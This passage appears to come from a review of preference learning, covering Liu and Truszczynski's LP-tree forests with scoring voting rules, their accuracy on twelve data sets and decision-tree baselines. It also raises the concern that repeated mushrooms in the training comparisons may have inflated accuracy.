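*Preference Learning and Optimization for Partial Lexicographic Preference Forests over Combinatorial Domains* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2018) avoids such circles by using voting rules that give every option a score. Under the Borda rule, for example, each tree gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so X, Y and Z tie. On the same twelve data sets, forests of 1,000 trees averaged 89–91% accuracy, depending on the rule, compared with 87% for a single tree. Borda did best and the simple pairwise majority did worst. Trees learned from 50 comparisons made better forests than trees learned from 100 or 200.

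The choice of rule made little difference to the final rankings, but finding the top-scoring option is NP-hard for several rules, including Borda. One family of rules uses only each tree's top few groups of options, and a standard solver found the winner under these rules within 0.2 seconds, even with 1,000 trees. That winner was also at or near the top under the other rules, so a shop could use it as a quick recommendation.

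Ordinary decision trees, which take two options as input and predict which is better, were far more accurate in the 2018 experiments, at about 99%. In 2016, Liu and Truszczynski had reported that decision trees rarely beat LP-trees by more than 3 points. They attribute the later result to the decision trees' large size. The test design may also have raised the trees' accuracy. The mushroom data contain only 184 different mushrooms, and each appears in about 64 of the training comparisons, so a large enough model could learn which individual mushrooms are edible without finding a general rule. Keeping some mushrooms out of the training comparisons entirely, as ILASP3's stricter test did with cars, would show how accurate the trees are on new mushrooms. A decision tree's predictions can also be cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and there is no quick way to find the best option from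 the tree.
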